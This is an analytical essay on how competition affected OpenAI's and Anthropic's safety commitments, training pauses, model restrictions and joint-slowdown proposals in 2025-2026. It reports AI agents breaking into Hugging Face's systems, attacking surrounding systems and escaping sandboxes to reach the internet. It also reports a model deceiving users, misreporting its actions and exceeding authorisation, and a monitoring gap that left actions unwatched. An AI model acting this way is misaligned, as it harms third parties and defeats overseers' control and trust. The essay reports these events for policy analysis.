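OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities OpenAI considers dangerous and what safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. In April 2025 the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

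The last condition limits how far two developers could weaken their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 4. OpenAI could drop to 5, but not to 4. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't cite OpenAI's 5 to justify going lower, because 5 is higher than its own 4. But the developer with the weakest safeguards still determines how far the others may lower theirs.

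Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. It came shortly after reports, mentioned by The Decoder, that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any adjustment under the clause, and the changes it announced in the summer of 2026 made its requirements stricter.

Anthropic made a larger concession to competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

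When Anthropic narrowed its AI safety pledge, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Whether a lone pause makes people less safe depends partly on how many customers leave. Suppose a careful developer has a million users and a new model that isn't quite ready. The new model would cause 20 serious failures a year among those users, the old one causes 5, and a careless rival's model would cause 30. If the developer holds back the new model and a share f of its users move to the rival, the number of failures is:

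30f + 5(1 − f) = 5 + 25f

This is below 20 unless more than 60% of users leave. Even after the uninstalls of February 2026, ChatGPT had only 2% fewer US app users than a week earlier. Anthropic's argument is stronger for training than for releases, because a rival that is first to build a dangerous model could do great harm without winning any customers.

Dropping the promise had no visible effect on Anthropic's users, though Claude's surge in US downloads a few days later would have hidden any small loss of users. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

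In June, Anthropic supported a pause on the condition that several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, stop under the same terms (Fortune, 2026). This is a reasonable position for a company in a race, since it loses no ground by stopping if its rivals stop too. But Anthropic does not have to stop until they all agree, and any one of them can prevent that by refusing.

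### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It later confirmed the Critical rating, which means that with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

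OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused training despite competitive pressure to continue. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said it did this to isolate the training systems better, monitor them more closely and gather stronger evidence that the models would behave as intended.

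OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. One ongoing burden is monitoring, which takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. A research team with a fixed amount of computing would therefore do about 17% less work when that work is monitored, since 1/1.2 is about 0.83.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some work, though OpenAI couldn't count on Anthropic, its closest competitor, to do so. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several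 weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting.

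According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research discovered several new vulnerabilities during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs.

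Neither pause gave users much to react to, because a training pause takes nothing away from people who already use ChatGPT. It gives them a reason to leave only if a rival releases something better in the meantime. There seem to be no published figures linking either pause to a change in subscriptions or use.

### Restrictions that customers could notice

The limits on GPT-6 Astra affected customers more directly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features at first, and that other defenders would get access later. A company that sells security software might well have paid for those features, and a rival that offered them without such limits could have won its business.

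OpenAI warned that the safeguards would occasionally slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user might have to review an action before the assistant continued, but in software built on the model, the task would stop.

Even accurate safeguards can interrupt many more honest users than attackers. If 100 of every million tasks are attempted attacks, safeguards that stop 90 of those attacks but interrupt 1% of legitimate tasks would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate tasks, or about 111 for every attack they stop.

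OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra is safer in some ways than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried in 56% of runs to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran both tests without some of the safeguards in the commercial product, so the figures don't describe normal use.

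At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks but showed more deceptive behaviour, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it also did not keep well enough to what users had authorised.

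OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a commercially bad time. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, points out that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and that OpenAI was about to hold its annual conference for software developers, where it usually presents new products. Many of those developers want a model that, like Astra, persists with difficult work.

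OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to hold it back. Some customers would discover that the agent had made changes without permission and misreported what it did, and they would cancel their contracts. But false reports make the failure harder to detect, and other customers might not find out for months, so this reason was weaker than it would be for an obvious fault.

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 after the public had used it and complained. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI acted on internal tests before any customer had the model, so user ratings or cancellations couldn't have prompted the decision, though OpenAI could have anticipated both.

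### Anthropic's delays

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports a claim by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. The blog is sceptical of the company's later and better-known delay.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued.

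Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If the whole delay carried over to the finished model, it would erase nearly half of a three-month lead.

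Anthropic's customers lost much less at first. Tech Trenches points out that the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Nobody outside the company had seen the original training schedule, so outsiders can't check how long the delay was. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October provides some supporting evidence, since it already mentioned a delay of more than a month. It also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A false statement in the prospectus could have had legal consequences, which makes the delay more believable.

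Investors didn't seem alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% that day, but a major stock index also added the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors reward caution, and it doesn't measure users' opinions.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

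Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short. The effect of a waiting period depends on how often new models arrive. If a developer finished one every 90 days, a 14-day wait would prevent its newest model from being used for capability research about 16% of the time. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would raise that figure to between two-thirds and 100%. At 90 days, each model would have a successor by the time its waiting period ended.

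### Proposals to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Amodei argues for acting together and gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and he fears that a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He also acknowledges that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" that makes such risks worse.

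He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.

2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.

3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

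Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also backed Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead.

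Altman's promise is an example of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's precaution pressures others to match it. In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes how he encourages this through recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

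This is plausible, because a company that can't hire good researchers will fall behind. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also says the evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised, partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property. Companies may find it much easier to match a rival's announcement than an expensive practice.

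In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. A leader has a selfish reason to prefer a joint slowdown. If it has a three-month lead and pauses alone for two months, its lead shrinks to one month, but if everyone pauses, it keeps all three. This doesn't make the proposal bad, since a joint slowdown would give every developer more time for safety work.

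If OpenAI was behind, Altman's support for a joint slowdown is more informative than Amodei's, because a slowdown would preserve OpenAI's disadvantage. Both companies might still gain from rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow, one of the complaints Freedom Bunker reported.

The second step is harder because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, US President Donald Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

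On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press article, describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its commitments risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. An auditor can reveal a breach, but this only helps if the developer then faces consequences.

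Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit their models to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement and allow for slower development in general. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the law. That liability would give developers a reason to fix dangers the rules had missed.

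OpenAI has also asked for binding rules, calling on California to amend SB 53, its frontier AI safety law, to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI was already using considerable computing power to monitor its most capable models this way. The amendment would place the same burden on its rivals, so OpenAI's safety staff and shareholders could both favour it.

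### Why developers held back

OpenAI's decisions mostly followed events or test results that were hard to ignore. The table lists what came before each decision and what customers lost.

| Decision | What came before it | What customers lost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | Some time, since parts of Astra's release came later |
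| Limits on GPT-6 Astra | Tests that put it at the Critical level | Advanced cyber features and some uninterrupted work |
| OpenAI's September training pause | A research model's unauthorised internet access | Nothing immediate |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests showing deception and unauthorised actions | A more persistent model |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Stricter internal requirements, but no incident, according to Amodei | Nothing immediate |

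Incidents best explain OpenAI's two training pauses. The company gave the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the first. After the second, it restarted training only once it had fixed the weaknesses its agents had found. Both failures were also easy to trace to OpenAI. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These organisations can complain, sue or refuse to buy its products.

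Regulation probably contributed, but existing law doesn't seem to have required everything OpenAI did. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The prospect of stricter laws may have mattered more. In August, after several developers had disclosed security incidents, US lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

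Staff can influence a developer in ways that ordinary users can't. A researcher who quits takes away skills that are hard to replace and can explain exactly what was wrong, combining what Hirschman called exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). According to Alberto, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation and his public post about it brought safety concerns into the mainstream shortly before Amodei's first essay. That essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees. But the timing doesn't show that the resignation or the letter changed Anthropic's plans.

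Customers' influence is the hardest to assess. None of the companies said it had slowed down because users were leaving or asking for more safety. Business customers may still have had some influence, since a bank won't buy an agent that ignores its instructions. Consumers could see little of what was happening apart from the restrictions on Astra.

OpenAI is well placed to measure how customers respond to those restrictions. It could compare legitimate tasks that its safeguards narrowly blocked with similar tasks they narrowly allowed, and see how many users in each group cancelled over the next three months. If interruptions drive away many honest customers, a rival with looser safeguards would have an advantage that grows with every additional check. If few leave, OpenAI could remain more careful than its competitors for much longer.
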